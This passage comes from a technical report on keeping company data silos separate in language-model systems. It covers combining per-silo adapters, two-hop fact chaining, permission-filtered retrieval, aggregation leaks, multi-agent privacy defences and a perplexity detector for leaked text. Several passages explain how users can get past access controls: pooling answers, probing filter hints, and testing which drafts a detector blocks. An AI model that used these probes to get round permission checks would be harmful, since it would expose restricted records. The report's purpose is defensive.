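where each answer stands for a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. When the pattern is exactly φ₁, this moves a full point from the old answer to Norvik. When another pattern partly overlaps with φ₁, it moves part of a point. The contracts adapter has the same form, with the pattern for "Norvik contract-end" and the answer "March".

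The two-hop prompt "Ruiz visited contract-end" produces a third pattern that overlaps with both of the others. The two adapters together therefore add

s₁ (Norvik − old answer) + s₂ (March − old answer)

where s₁ and s₂ are both above zero. The result is a mixture of a supplier and a month, when only the second term should be there.

The proof includes a formula for the overlaps. If every token has an independent random vector of the same length, s₁ is about 0.41 and s₂ is about 0.57, so March, the correct answer, gets a bigger boost than Norvik. But the contracts adapter would give March the same 0.57 if the question were about Hale, who visited Delmar. If the adapter also learns Delmar's date, September gets exactly the same boost as March, whoever the traveller is. Chen and colleagues extend the reasoning to weighted averages, concatenation and a routing method called Arrow. They note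 that changing the weights can produce one particular correct answer "for the wrong reasons".

The proof is weaker evidence about separate silos than it seems. A one-layer network can't do a second lookup because it must go directly from the prompt's pattern to an answer. One adapter trained on both facts would fail in the same way, unless its training also included the two-hop answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to one layer as a limitation and tested whether the conclusion holds for full-sized models.

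### The experiment with spouses and homes

Their test facts took the form "A's spouse is B" and "B lives in C", and the test question asked where A's spouse lives. There were 100 such triples, each worded in 50 ways, with four of the wordings kept out of training. One dataset used invented names and places, one used invented names with real places, and one used real names and places in false combinations, so that the base model couldn't answer from its earlier training. The six base models had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

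The researchers trained one adapter on the marriages and another on the homes. They combined the two by plain averaging or with Arrow, which weights each adapter by how closely its main direction matches the model's current internal vector. They also trained a single adapter on both sets of facts, which corresponds to the joint baseline. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, and its results for the separate adapters use Arrow.

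| Names and places | Two separate adapters | One adapter trained on both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented | 0–6% | 0–3% |
| Invented names, real places | 2.9–7.8% | 2.9–8.8% |
| Both real | 1–8.8% | 5.9–10.9% |

The separately trained adapters failed almost completely when combined, even with prompts to reason step by step, and the jointly trained adapter hardly did better. Separating the facts therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, because the models couldn't chain the facts even when they had learned them together. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the paper mentions step-by-step prompting only for the combined adapters.

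An adapter trained directly on the two-hop answers scored 100% by itself. Averaging it with the other two adapters lowered accuracy on the real names to between 11% and 57%, while combining them with Arrow kept it between 73.5% and 100%. A company that trained on the combined answers would need access to both silos and would still need a good rule for combining adapters.

### Practice examples that make chaining work

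Chen and colleagues then added practice material to the adapters' training. For the dataset with real names, this material stated the marriages and homes of invented people and included two-hop questions with worked answers. Each worked answer contains two simpler questions, each followed by its answer, first who the person's spouse is and then where the spouse lives. None of the invented people appeared in the test.

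| Added to training | Accuracy across six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–8.8% |
| Marriages, homes and two-hop answers without reasoning, in both adapters | 1–11.8% |
| Full practice set, in the marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7% |
| Full practice set, in the home adapter only | 10.8–35.3% |
| Worked two-hop answers alone, in both adapters | 40.2–87.3% |
| Full practice set in both adapters | 73.5–95.1% |

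Most of the gain comes from the written reasoning. When the two-hop examples gave only the final answer, accuracy never rose above 11.8%. When the examples included the reasoning steps, the models learned to write out the bridge, and each adapter then had to complete a sentence much like those it was trained on. Step-by-step prompting without this training had failed, probably because neither adapter had learned to continue text in that format.

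These high figures come from practice on invented names and tests on real, well-known ones. When the researchers swapped the two, practice helped much less. A company's suppliers and employees are mostly unknown to a base model, so the company's silos may be closer to this harder case.

### Whether shared examples respect the separation

Both adapters were trained on the same practice set, which could weaken the separation between silos. For the manager's company, a practice example might ask when the contract ends for the supplier that an invented traveller visited, then name an invented supplier and date. The example contains no record from either silo. If its writer also didn't consult the records, rewriting the contracts would leave the travel adapter unchanged, so the contracts' contents stay in their own silo.

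However, the example reveals that silo B lists an end date for each supplier's contract. That is harmless here, but suppose the company wanted to let the chief auditor chain travel records with audit files. It would then train the travel adapter on questions such as "What do the auditors suspect the supplier that Dabix visited of?" Anyone with permission for the travel records could then discover that the company keeps files on suppliers under suspicion. Alabdulkareem and colleagues warn that a database's schema, its list of tables and columns, is often highly sensitive in itself.

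Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests a way round this. They used a different practice set for each adapter, training the marriage adapter to find where a person's spouse studies and the home adapter to find where a person's child lives. Neither was trained on the combination used in the test or on the other's type of fact. Accuracy was still between 43.1% and 92.2%, and above 80% for every model except the smallest. By analogy, the travel adapter's practice set could use public facts, such as the city where a supplier has its head office, and the contracts adapter's could involve finding the contract of a supplier described by its city, so that neither set would mention the other silo's contents.

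A shared adapter might also hold the pattern of reasoning. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) first trains an adapter on general examples of a task, freezes it, and then trains each document's adapter on top of it. The paper cautions that this doesn't guarantee a clean separation between the task and the documents' facts. Every user would load the shared adapter, so it would be safe for silos only if its examples came from public or invented material. It is also unclear whether this approach would work as well, since practice in only one of the two adapters was much less effective in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

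The pattern may not hold for many relations at once. In a larger test, Chen and colleagues trained adapters on five single relations and five two-hop combinations, then asked about a combination they had left out. The adapters still composed very poorly.

### Why models struggle to chain facts silently

Several 2026 studies examine two-hop questions in settings with no adapters to combine. They help separate the effect of dividing the data from a general weakness of language models on such questions.

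In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave facts such as a birthday and an employer, and named one friend and one enemy. The models answered 97% of direct questions correctly but almost no questions like "When was X's friend born?" Increasing the model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

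The researchers then added text that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. They tried nine formats, and the best one raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to 76%. Accuracy on questions about everyone else never exceeded 2%, so the models had apparently learned associations for particular people rather than a general method.

This is discouraging for silos because private records resemble the people left out. Under strict separation, no training text connects Ruiz's trip to Norvik's contract. Text that named the bridge didn't help by itself in this experiment, unlike the worked answers in Chen and colleagues' study, probably because Karmim and colleagues required the model to answer immediately, so it couldn't write the bridge down first.

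*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught an eight-layer model 40,000 invented facts and kept 5% of them out of all two-hop training. The model could chain two facts if the second had appeared in other two-hop examples, even when the first had not. It always failed if the second fact had been kept out.

The researchers examined the model's internal layers and found that it had identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer. The remaining layers then had to look up the second fact. But when the model learned that fact from a direct question, the early layers had already found the answer, so the later layers only had to pass it on and never learned to do the lookup.

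For the manager's question, the second fact is in silo B, so the company could train B's adapter on questions that identify a supplier indirectly, such as "When does the contract of our largest supplier end?" This training would need only B's own records. B's later layers might then learn to look up a date for a supplier that the text doesn't name. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this remedy, and it is unknown whether it would work when another silo's adapter supplies the bridge.

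Zhang and colleagues' solution was to run the same layers twice, so that the second pass could reuse the lookup learned in the first. This raised accuracy on the failed questions to between 62% and 79% for facts written in ordinary language. However, in Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), a looped model failed almost as badly as an ordinary one on questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. They then designed models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary word. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly if training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, as it normally does for language models, accuracy rose and then fell.

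Larger models do slightly better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to chain two facts silently begins to appear only in its largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Even there, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. All these results concern answers without written steps, so they don't show that a model would fail if it reasoned in writing.

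### Facts in an adapter and facts in the prompt

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, tested whether it matters where each fact is stored. A fact could be in the base model (Qwen3-8B), an adapter or the prompt. They used a hypernetwork, a separate network that reads a text and produces an adapter for it in one pass.

The first test had only one chain of facts per question, so a model could find the answer by picking the only item of the right kind. If a company had just one contract on file, for example, the answer would be "March" regardless of who had travelled. The second test therefore added a parallel chain with the same relations, such as Hale's visit to Delmar and Delmar's contract. The last column averages the results for questions about the two chains.

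| First fact | Second fact | Correct, one chain | Correct, two chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80% | 81% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83% | 63% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3% | 1% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96% | 2% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55% | 15% |

The model combined its own knowledge with the prompt fairly well, but every pairing that involved an adapter failed once there were two chains. The drop from 96% to 2% shows how an easy test can mislead, since almost all of the apparent success came from a shortcut. When the base model held the first fact and the adapter the second, 95% of answers in the one-chain test gave only the bridge entity, which in the running example would be like answering "Norvik" to a question about a date.

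None of these pairings used two adapters, which is what the manager needs, but two adapters are unlikely to work better together than one adapter with a well-trained base model. A more serious reservation is that generated adapters differ from trained ones. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters trained on different passages were almost perpendicular, with average cosines between 0.001 and 0.025, while the average for adapters from the hypernetwork that Zheng and colleagues used was 0.89. The hypernetwork's adapters for different texts are therefore very similar, which may make it harder for them to distinguish one chain from another.

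Yang and colleagues use that similarity. Their hypernetwork turns each document into an intermediate code and then turns the code into an adapter. They combine the codes of several documents and produce one adapter from the result, which consistently worked better than merging finished adapters. This could suit restricted silos, because the system can learn to combine codes using public passages and then do the same with private ones. But each question in their main tests concerned a single passage, so they measured how well the combined adapter retained facts and didn't test whether it could chain them.

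There is little direct evidence on how document adapters handle chained questions. Back and colleagues note that an earlier system, PRAG, merged adapters successfully for questions with several sources, but the documents were short and clearly distinct. Rakotonirina and colleagues add that those documents came from Wikipedia, so the base model had presumably seen them already. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) tried to measure chaining with a separate adapter for each entity. But the facts the test supplied as relevant often didn't bear on the question, so the model failed even with all of them in its prompt. The paper therefore reports no result on chaining and calls it the central open problem.

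### Asking each silo's model in turn

The system can avoid silent chaining altogether by passing text between the silo models. For the question about Ruiz, this would take four steps:

1. The base model receives the question and short descriptions of the silos the manager may read. It splits the question into two: which supplier Ruiz visited, and when that supplier's contract ends.
2. A program loads A's adapter and asks the first question. The model answers "Norvik".
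3. The program puts this name into the second question, loads B's adapter instead, and asks when Norvik's contract ends.
4. The model answers "31 March", and the base model writes the reply.

Each step is an ordinary question about one silo, so the system never has to merge adapters or compare their logits. Each token also requires only one run of the model. The containment argument is unchanged, because the program loads only permitted adapters. The same permissions can apply to the descriptions in the first step, so the manager's session needn't include a description of the audit files. Practice examples built into an adapter can't be restricted this way, since everyone who uses the adapter gets them.

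The order of the steps depends on the question. To find out who visited a supplier whose contract ends in March, the system has to query B's model first and then A's. B's adapter must then retrieve a supplier from a month, and training on questions that go from supplier to month may not be enough. If forty contracts end in March, B's model has to return all forty, and the program may have to query A's model about each one. A database is more reliable at finding every match and looking each one up.

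Errors also accumulate. If each of the two steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the final answer is right 81% of the time. An error in the first step can be hard to notice. Suppose the manager asks about an employee who made no visits. An overconfident travel model might output "Delmar", and the contracts model would then correctly return 30 September as the end date of Delmar's contract. The reply would be wrong even though the date came from a real record. The program can reduce this risk by allowing "no record" as an answer and showing the manager the intermediate result.

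None of the studies above tests this procedure on separately trained silo adapters, so the best support for it is indirect. Chen and colleagues' adapters succeeded once they had learned to write out the bridge, and Karmim and colleagues list decomposition (splitting up the question) among the existing solutions to the two-hop problem. The intermediate answers can also leak information, for example if one step uses a silo that the user is not allowed to read.

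### Retrieval with a permission filter

The other way to pass text keeps the silos' contents out of the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. Before the search begins, ordinary code excludes every document outside the manager's permission set. The model then reads Ruiz's travel record and Norvik's contract in the same prompt.

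The proof of containment still holds when permitted documents replace the permitted adapters, provided that no forbidden document has influenced the search program.

The filter has to be deterministic, like the lookup that selects adapters. *ARBITER* (2025) instead uses a chain of AI filters to enforce access rules and reports 85% accuracy on synthetic data.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) applies the same deterministic principle to retrieval and fine-tuning. It allows a user to query a fine-tuned model only if they have permission for all its training data, and requires that everyone who receives the output be authorised to see its contents. If the manager asks for an email to the clerk about Norvik, the system should use only documents that both of them may read.

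Alabdulkareem and colleagues give several reasons for preferring adapters. They argue that a system can't retrieve well from a field it doesn't understand. In their 2025 paper, they also write that RAG often needs carefully designed prompts and may struggle to combine knowledge from unrelated sources. They suggest that a model may handle complex tasks more fluently when training has built the knowledge into its weights. But neither of their papers compares adapters with retrieval in an experiment, and they concede that putting the permitted schemas in the prompt is simpler for practical SQL.

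The claim about unrelated sources seems the weakest. Models have much more trouble combining facts stored in weights than facts in a prompt. Karmim and colleagues note that earlier research found no comparable two-hop failure when the facts were in the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues also got better results with the prompt than with the adapter.

The claim about understanding is stronger. A search program may fail to match related documents if they use specialised terms or code names. It also has trouble with two-hop questions. A search for "the supplier that Ruiz visited" should find Ruiz's travel record, but it may miss Norvik's contract, which never mentions Ruiz. The system can handle this by running a second search, for Norvik's contract, after the model has read the travel record. This is the same procedure as querying the silo models in turn, with a search in place of each adapter.

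Rakotonirina and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-8B. The model averaged 73.6 on five sets of questions with the right document in the prompt, 64.5 with an adapter trained on that document, and 24.9 with neither. On calculations from earnings reports, it scored 66.8 with the document in the prompt and 49.0 with the adapter. The gap was much larger when the system had to use several documents. As the search returned more documents, scores held steady or rose when the documents were in the prompt, while merged adapters lost most of the improvement they had provided.

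Each of these questions concerned one document, and the model was small. Still, the comparison is more relevant to a company with document silos than the SQL experiments are, and it clearly favours retrieval. Adapters take less compute to run because they add nothing to the prompt, however long the document is. Putting a document in the prompt added between about 1,000 and 11,000 tokens, which the model had to process again for every question unless the system saved the results.

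A company could also use an adapter to teach the model a silo's terminology and retrieval to supply the facts. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which combining text and adapters worked best. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the system should then retrieve both facts in a chain, because the model rarely combined a fact in the prompt correctly with one in an adapter. The adapter can also contradict the retrieved text. When Zheng and colleagues tested conflicting facts in the base model, the adapter and the prompt, the answer matched the prompt 57% of the time and the adapter 27%. If Norvik's contract were extended and nobody retrained B's adapter, the manager could still get the old date even with the new contract in the prompt.

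## What can leak through permitted answers

Containment guarantees only that silo C has no effect on the manager's answer, whether the system takes its facts from adapters or retrieved documents. It doesn't limit what the manager can work out from A and B.

Suppose the company secretly plans to take over Delmar. Silo A lists visits to Delmar by Hale in March and Okafor in June, and everyone at the company knows that Hale is its finance director and Okafor is an acquisitions lawyer. They could have gone to negotiate a new contract. Silo B shows that Delmar's contract ends on 30 September and that nobody has drafted a renewal, so the company could be dropping the supplier. Each silo alone has an innocent explanation, but the two explanations conflict. A company that is dropping a supplier has little reason to send its finance director there, and one that is negotiating a new contract should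 have a draft on file. If the manager asks why Hale and Okafor went to Delmar, the system might answer that they probably went to discuss buying it.

The plan may be in a fourth silo that the manager can't read, or in no file at all. Containment holds either way, because the answer came from A and B alone.

A clerk with both files could reach the same conclusion, but only after thinking to compare them. A model might compare them in response to a vague question about Delmar. A system that is better at connecting facts from two silos is therefore more useful to the manager, but also more likely to reveal a takeover.

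*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in systems built on language models, distinguishes inference from composition. In inference, a single response lets someone deduce a hidden fact, as when the system suggests the purchase itself. In composition, someone can deduce the fact only by combining two or more responses, as when the manager asks who visited Delmar, then asks about its contract, and draws the conclusion alone. A filter that checks each answer separately might catch the suggestion of a purchase but would pass both factual answers.

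According to the survey, accurate data can also reach the wrong person or serve the wrong purpose without any technical leak. If the manager uses the travel records to check up on Ruiz's private life, the permission system records an authorised user reading an authorised silo.

### Tests with several agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how often harmless answers add up to a harmful one. They gave each of several language-model agents a table that revealed little by itself. In one scenario, one table matched customers' names to ID numbers, another listed purchases by ID number, and a third held insurance claims. Someone who combined them could conclude that a customer named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one.

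There were 119 scenarios, covering both sensitive conclusions and harmless ones that the agents should have helped with. The attacker, Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for reaching the conclusion, so the results approximate the most that an attacker with perfect planning could obtain. Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 took turns as the defending agents, with three main kinds of defence:

| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
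|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons before it answers | 31–39% (Qwen and Gemini) | 64–76% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their question histories, and any one can veto an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The shared defence gave the best balance, but it still let through at least one sensitive question in ten and failed about a third of the harmless tasks. The comparison also favours the two stronger defences, because their agents had a list of the sensitive fragments and the agents using plain reasoning did not. A company would have to write such a list in advance, and whoever wrote it would need to know about the takeover.

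Sharing histories passes information between silos even though the agents don't share their tables. The histories include earlier answers, so the agent for contracts receives facts from the travel records. A company could avoid this by running the check inside the user's own session, on the answers that user has already received. The check would then load only information the user is allowed to see.

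These agents looked up facts in tables and decided whether to answer. Silo adapters include no such step unless the company adds one, so an undefended composed model would presumably give every permitted fact to anyone who asked the right questions.

### What the classical results cover

Designers of multilevel databases, which hold records at several clearance levels in one system, have long called this the aggregation problem. The theory behind those systems explains why the usual rules don't solve it. Vanagas and colleagues trace their work to three papers from that period.

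In Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model, every piece of information has a security class, and anything computed from several pieces gets the lowest class that covers them all. In the running example, a conclusion drawn from A and B gets the class "A and B", so the manager, who has permission for both, can read it. The rule makes a result at least as restricted as its sources. In aggregation, however, the result should be more restricted than all of its sources together, and only a person who recognises the danger can assign that stricter class.

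The company could forbid anyone below director level to hold both permissions. That would keep the takeover secret, but it would also stop the manager from asking about Ruiz and Norvik. The company could instead restrict only the records about Delmar, but a manager who finds every other supplier in the files could infer that information about Delmar is being withheld.

Non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that the actions of one group of users have no effect on what another group can observe. Containment is the same kind of requirement, applied to changes to silo C instead of users' actions. In 1988 Daryl McCullough showed that systems with a security property of this type can lose it when they are connected. Vanagas and colleagues note that researchers have studied ever since which stronger conditions survive connection and what drawbacks they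 have.

Two programs can each follow their own access rules and still leak information when used together. The company's chat service answers the chief auditor from all three silos and sends the answers to nobody else. Its training program trains A's adapter only on the files in A. Now the auditor asks the chat service for a note to travelling staff, receives "Postpone visits to Norvik until the false-invoicing inquiry ends", and saves it with the travel plans in A. At the next update, the training program puts the inquiry into A's adapter. Denning's rule would prevent this leak, because the note has the class "A, B and C" and can't go into a file with the class "A". The company therefore needs to label what its models write as well as what people write.

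Chains of agents raise the same concern within a single request. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a pipeline in which each agent has its own sensitive information that later agents cannot read directly. That information can still reach the final output, because each agent's output depends statistically on its sensitive information and the next agent builds on that output. For example, an assistant that schedules supplier meetings might ask an audit agent about Norvik, receive the answer "not this quarter", and tell the manager about the delay without giving the reason.

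The safeguard for silo systems is to run every step with the permissions of the person who will read the result. If the audit agent runs with its own permissions on the manager's behalf, the computation again includes C's adapter and the proof of containment no longer applies. The same applies to querying the silo models in turn.

### Users who pool their answers

Rules about who may hold which permissions restrict individuals, but employees can share the answers they get. If one clerk may read only travel records and another only contracts, they can compare answers and find out everything a manager with access to both could.

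With separate adapters, each user's answers depend only on the adapters in that user's permission set, so the pooled answers of a group depend only on adapters that at least one member may use. If nobody in the group can read silo C, their pooled answers can't draw on C's adapter. But a ban on combining A with B works only if users don't cooperate, because someone with access to A and someone with access to B can pool their answers.

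Vanagas and colleagues use a lattice to describe both accumulated restrictions and pooled privileges. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a meet (the highest element below both) and a join (the lowest element above both). Their system gates one shared model by turning parts of it down for each user, rather than combining separately trained models, so its results apply to silo systems only by analogy.

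In one experiment, each of 84 parts of Qwen3-1.7B had a control with ten levels, which allows 10^84 configurations. Suppose instead there were only two controls, with levels from 1 to 10, and that the profile (3, 10) suppresses biology and (10, 5) suppresses chemistry. A user barred from both subjects gets the lower level of each control, (3, 5), which is called the meet. If two users, one with each profile, pool their answers, security has to hold at the higher level of each control, (10, 10), which is called the join and is the full model in this example.

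In the main experiment, three of the four joins were exactly the full model, because the profiles turned down different parts. This breaks no rule if one user may ask about biology and the other about chemistry. But if two users are both barred from biology by profiles that turn down different parts, each profile may pass its test alone while their join restores all of biology, so the company has to test the join as well. Separate silos don't have this problem, because if two permission sets both leave out C, so does their union.

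The proof about coalitions is also weaker than the lattice suggests. It shows that a group that sends each question to whichever member can answer it best does at least as well as that member. It sets no upper limit on how well people can answer questions by combining partial answers, as the two clerks do.

### Restrictions that accumulate

The security result concerns users under several restrictions at once. It assumes monotone elicitation, meaning that turning a control down never raises accuracy on a forbidden subject. A combined profile is then at most as accurate on that subject as either of the profiles it combines, so a restriction that worked alone still works when combined with others.

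The assumption does not always hold. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, turning down a single control raised accuracy, by up to 4.3 percentage points. But the proof needs the assumption only for comparisons between a combined profile and its parents. On held-out questions, no combined profile restored more than 2.4 points of the accuracy that a parent had suppressed, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

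The table gives the drop in held-out accuracy, in percentage points, and the factor by which perplexity on ordinary text rose. "Biology" and "chemistry" refer to the hazardous-knowledge questions. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the unrelated subjects are philosophy, history, law and economics.

| Profile | Biology | Chemistry | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects | Perplexity |
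|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
| Suppress chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
| Both | 6.8 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| Both, and computer attacks | 6.1 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

Combining profiles usually strengthened suppression. In 35 of 180 held-out comparisons, a combination suppressed a subject less than the original profile did, compared with 102 of 180 on the questions used to choose the profiles. But the suppression was weak. The full model scored 40.1 points above chance on biology, and the profile for both subjects removed only about a sixth of that margin, too little to contain a company's audit silo.

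There is no comparable guarantee for usefulness. Suppose the correct answer to every permitted question leads the next best by 5 logits, and two profiles, acting on different parts of the model, each reduce every lead by 3. Under either profile alone the lead is 2, so the model still answers every question correctly. Under both it is −1, and the model gets every question wrong. Therefore no formula can bound the combined loss from the separate losses. A mild version of this occurred in the experiment, where the model answered 92 questions correctly under each profile alone but got 3 of them wrong under both.

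Restrictions on separate silos don't cause this problem, since leaving C's adapter out of a session doesn't damage A's or B's. The arithmetic matters more when the system adds adapters. If two irrelevant adapters each reduce the right answer's lead by 3, the system could pass a test with either one but fail in a session with both. A company that has tested its silos in pairs therefore can't infer how well the system will work for a user with access to three.

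### Re-identification across silos

A company might use differential privacy, adding noise to its answers to protect individuals. That protection weakens as a user consults more silos. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, study the case where a person's records appear in several silos and each silo adds noise independently.

If silo i has privacy budget ε_i, the joint bound is the sum of all the ε_i, so three silos at ε = 1 have a joint bound of 3. One person's records can then change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of up to e³, or about 20, compared with 2.7 for a single silo. Liu and Li show that an ordinary noise mechanism can reach this bound.

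The bound doesn't determine when an attacker can pick out a person, so they analyse that separately. Imagine 500 employees and a yes-or-no fact about each one in every silo, as random as a coin toss. The attacker knows these facts for all 500 and receives one noisy answer per silo about an unnamed employee. The noise is randomised response, which gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite one otherwise. With n people, the threshold number of silos is

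k* = ln n / I₁

where I₁ is the mutual information between one answer and the person's identity, a measure of how much the answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty. For small ε it is about ε²/8, so k* is about 8 ln n / ε².

Well below k*, every attacker fails most of the time. Above about 2k*, the best attack provably succeeds almost always. In simulations, the attacker was right half the time at about 1.5k*. For 500 people, the formula gives these numbers of silos:

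| ε per silo | Chance that an answer is true | k* | Right half the time | Success proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 205 | 308 | 410 |
| 1 | 73% | 56 | 84 | 112 |
| 2 | 88% | 19 | 28 | 38 |

Three silos at ε = 1 are therefore far from enough, since three unreliable yes-or-no answers would leave dozens of the 500 employees equally likely. But the model allows only one answer per silo, and a chatbot user can ask as many questions as they like. If each new answer about a different fact uses another ε of 1, an attacker reaches 56 answers after asking each of the three silos nineteen questions. An attacker who already suspects a few people needs fewer answers. Other kinds of noise can be safer, and Liu and Li calculate that typical Gaussian noise would raise the threshold by a factor of about 24.

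A composed model adds no noise. With exact answers, I₁ is ln 2, and the threshold for 500 people falls to nine. So if the company has removed names from a silo and relaxed its permissions in return, a user who can also read a silo with names may restore the missing names by matching a few details.

Liu and Li also construct a case in which neither of two silos alone reveals anything. Suppose the company records whether it will buy Delmar as 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Silo A holds a random bit. Silo B holds the same bit if the answer is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Each bit is random by itself, but anyone with both can work out the answer. With randomised response at ε = 1 on each silo, a guess based on both is still right 61% of the time. An auditor who tests one silo at a time would find no leak, however good the test.

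For randomised response, they prove that silos acting independently can't prevent identification once there are enough of them, because no silo accounts for what the others have released. They sketch a remedy in which the silos keep a joint count of the answers given about each person and add more noise as the count nears the threshold. They leave the remedy's security analysis to later work.

### Components that all silos share

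A real system has parts besides the adapters, such as a shared document index, and the proof of containment covers them only if they meet the same conditions. Papernotes' summary of AC-LoRA describes a single store of embeddings for documents from every silo, which the system filters by permission before searching.

Whether a filter prevents leaks depends on when it runs. According to a 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, filtering after the model has written its answer is too late, because the model has already processed the forbidden document. A filter between the search and the model can also leak. Suppose the search finds the five best matches in the whole company, and the filter then deletes the forbidden ones. A search for Delmar returns five documents, but a search for Norvik returns only one, because the other four were audit files. The manager has not read those files but now has reason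 to think that someone is looking into Norvik.

Filtering before ranking removes this clue, but the ranking may still use statistics computed from every silo. Keyword search engines commonly give rare words more weight, so if hundreds of audit files mention Norvik, the name counts for less in the manager's searches too. The effect is faint, but containment requires that there be no effect at all, so the company should compute these statistics from the permitted silos alone or keep a separate index for each silo.

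Training on logs can spread information more widely. The chief auditor's conversations contain facts from silo C in both the questions and the answers. If the company uses all its logs to improve the base model or a shared baseline adapter, those facts reach every user, and the assumption that the base model contains nothing from any silo no longer holds. A conversation from the chief auditor's account belongs under the combined restrictions of A, B and C even if it seems to be about travel. Ratings need the same care, because a thumbs-up from the chief auditor on an answer about Norvik is a training signal that depends on the audit files.

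AC-LoRA also deliberately reveals some information. According to Huawei's code page, when the most relevant adapter is outside the user's permissions, the system hints that the most relevant information may not be accessible. It does this by searching a second time with full permissions, according to Papernotes.

The hint is useful because it warns the manager that an answer may be incomplete. But it depends on documents in silo C, so it violates containment even though C's adapter never enters the session. The manager could ask about "Norvik invoices" and then "Delmar invoices". If only the first question triggers the hint, a restricted silo probably has a close match for Norvik. The hint gives at most one yes-or-no answer per question, but the manager can ask about every supplier and every kind of misconduct.

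A safer version would use a public description of each silo instead of its documents. The system could then tell anyone who asks about invoicing irregularities that the audit department handles such questions. It would give the same answer whatever the audit files contained, even if there were no file on the supplier.

### Tracing a text to its silo

Some leaks will get past all of these measures, and the silo adapters can help to find them. Alabdulkareem and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper to scan text before it leaves the organisation, and also to monitor group conversations for information above the permissions of anyone present. For a text z, the score is minus the ratio of its perplexity with the silo's adapter to its perplexity under the base model:

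score = − e^(loss of z with the silo's adapter) / e^(loss of z with the base model alone)

Suppose the sentence "Auditors suspect Norvik of false invoicing" has a loss of 3.2 under the base model and 1.2 with C's adapter. The perplexity ratio is e^(−2), or about 0.14, so the score is −0.14. An ordinary sentence with losses of 3.0 and 2.9 scores −0.90. A score closer to zero suggests that the sentence came from C's silo. As in the reference attack, dividing by the base model's perplexity corrects for text that is easy to predict.

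They trained each detector on 80% of a silo's text and tested whether it could distinguish the remaining 20% from the other silos' text. They compared the score with Deep-SVDD, a neural network that learns what normal examples look like, and TF-IDF, which weights words by their frequency. The table gives the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Silo | Deep-SVDD | TF-IDF | Perplexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
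| Database 1 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 98.1% |
| Database 2 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 99.7% |
| Database 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 100.0% |
| DC Comics fan fiction | 26.4% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 48.0% | 63.7% | 100.0% |
| Marvel fan fiction | 15.5% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The perplexity score is excellent, but beating Deep-SVDD on fan fiction proves little, because Deep-SVDD scored below chance on all three fictional worlds. Its AUC of 15.5% on Marvel means that it usually ranked other stories as more typical of Marvel than actual Marvel stories. Reversing its ranking would give 84.5%, slightly better than TF-IDF. A detector this consistently wrong was probably responding to something other than the subject, or was set up badly. TF-IDF is the fairer baseline, and the perplexity score clearly beats it too.

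The test was also easier than finding leaks in a company's email. The detector had to distinguish one silo from two others on different subjects, whereas a company has to find a few leaks among ordinary emails about the same suppliers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily messages contain a leak, and the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Security staff would have to read about 200 false alarms to find the nine real leaks. The same researchers found with the fan fiction that identifying which silo or combination of silos a text came from can be harder still.

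The detector needs C's adapter to recognise C's text, so people without permission for C must not see its verdicts. Otherwise the manager could draft one email accusing Norvik and another accusing Delmar, and see which the system blocks. Sending alerts only to security staff and holding messages for review without giving a reason would make this harder, although a delay can also be a clue.

The method also relies on how closely a text resembles a silo's records. An email that says "We are buying Delmar" may not resemble anything in the travel records or the contracts, even if its writer inferred the takeover from those two silos alone.
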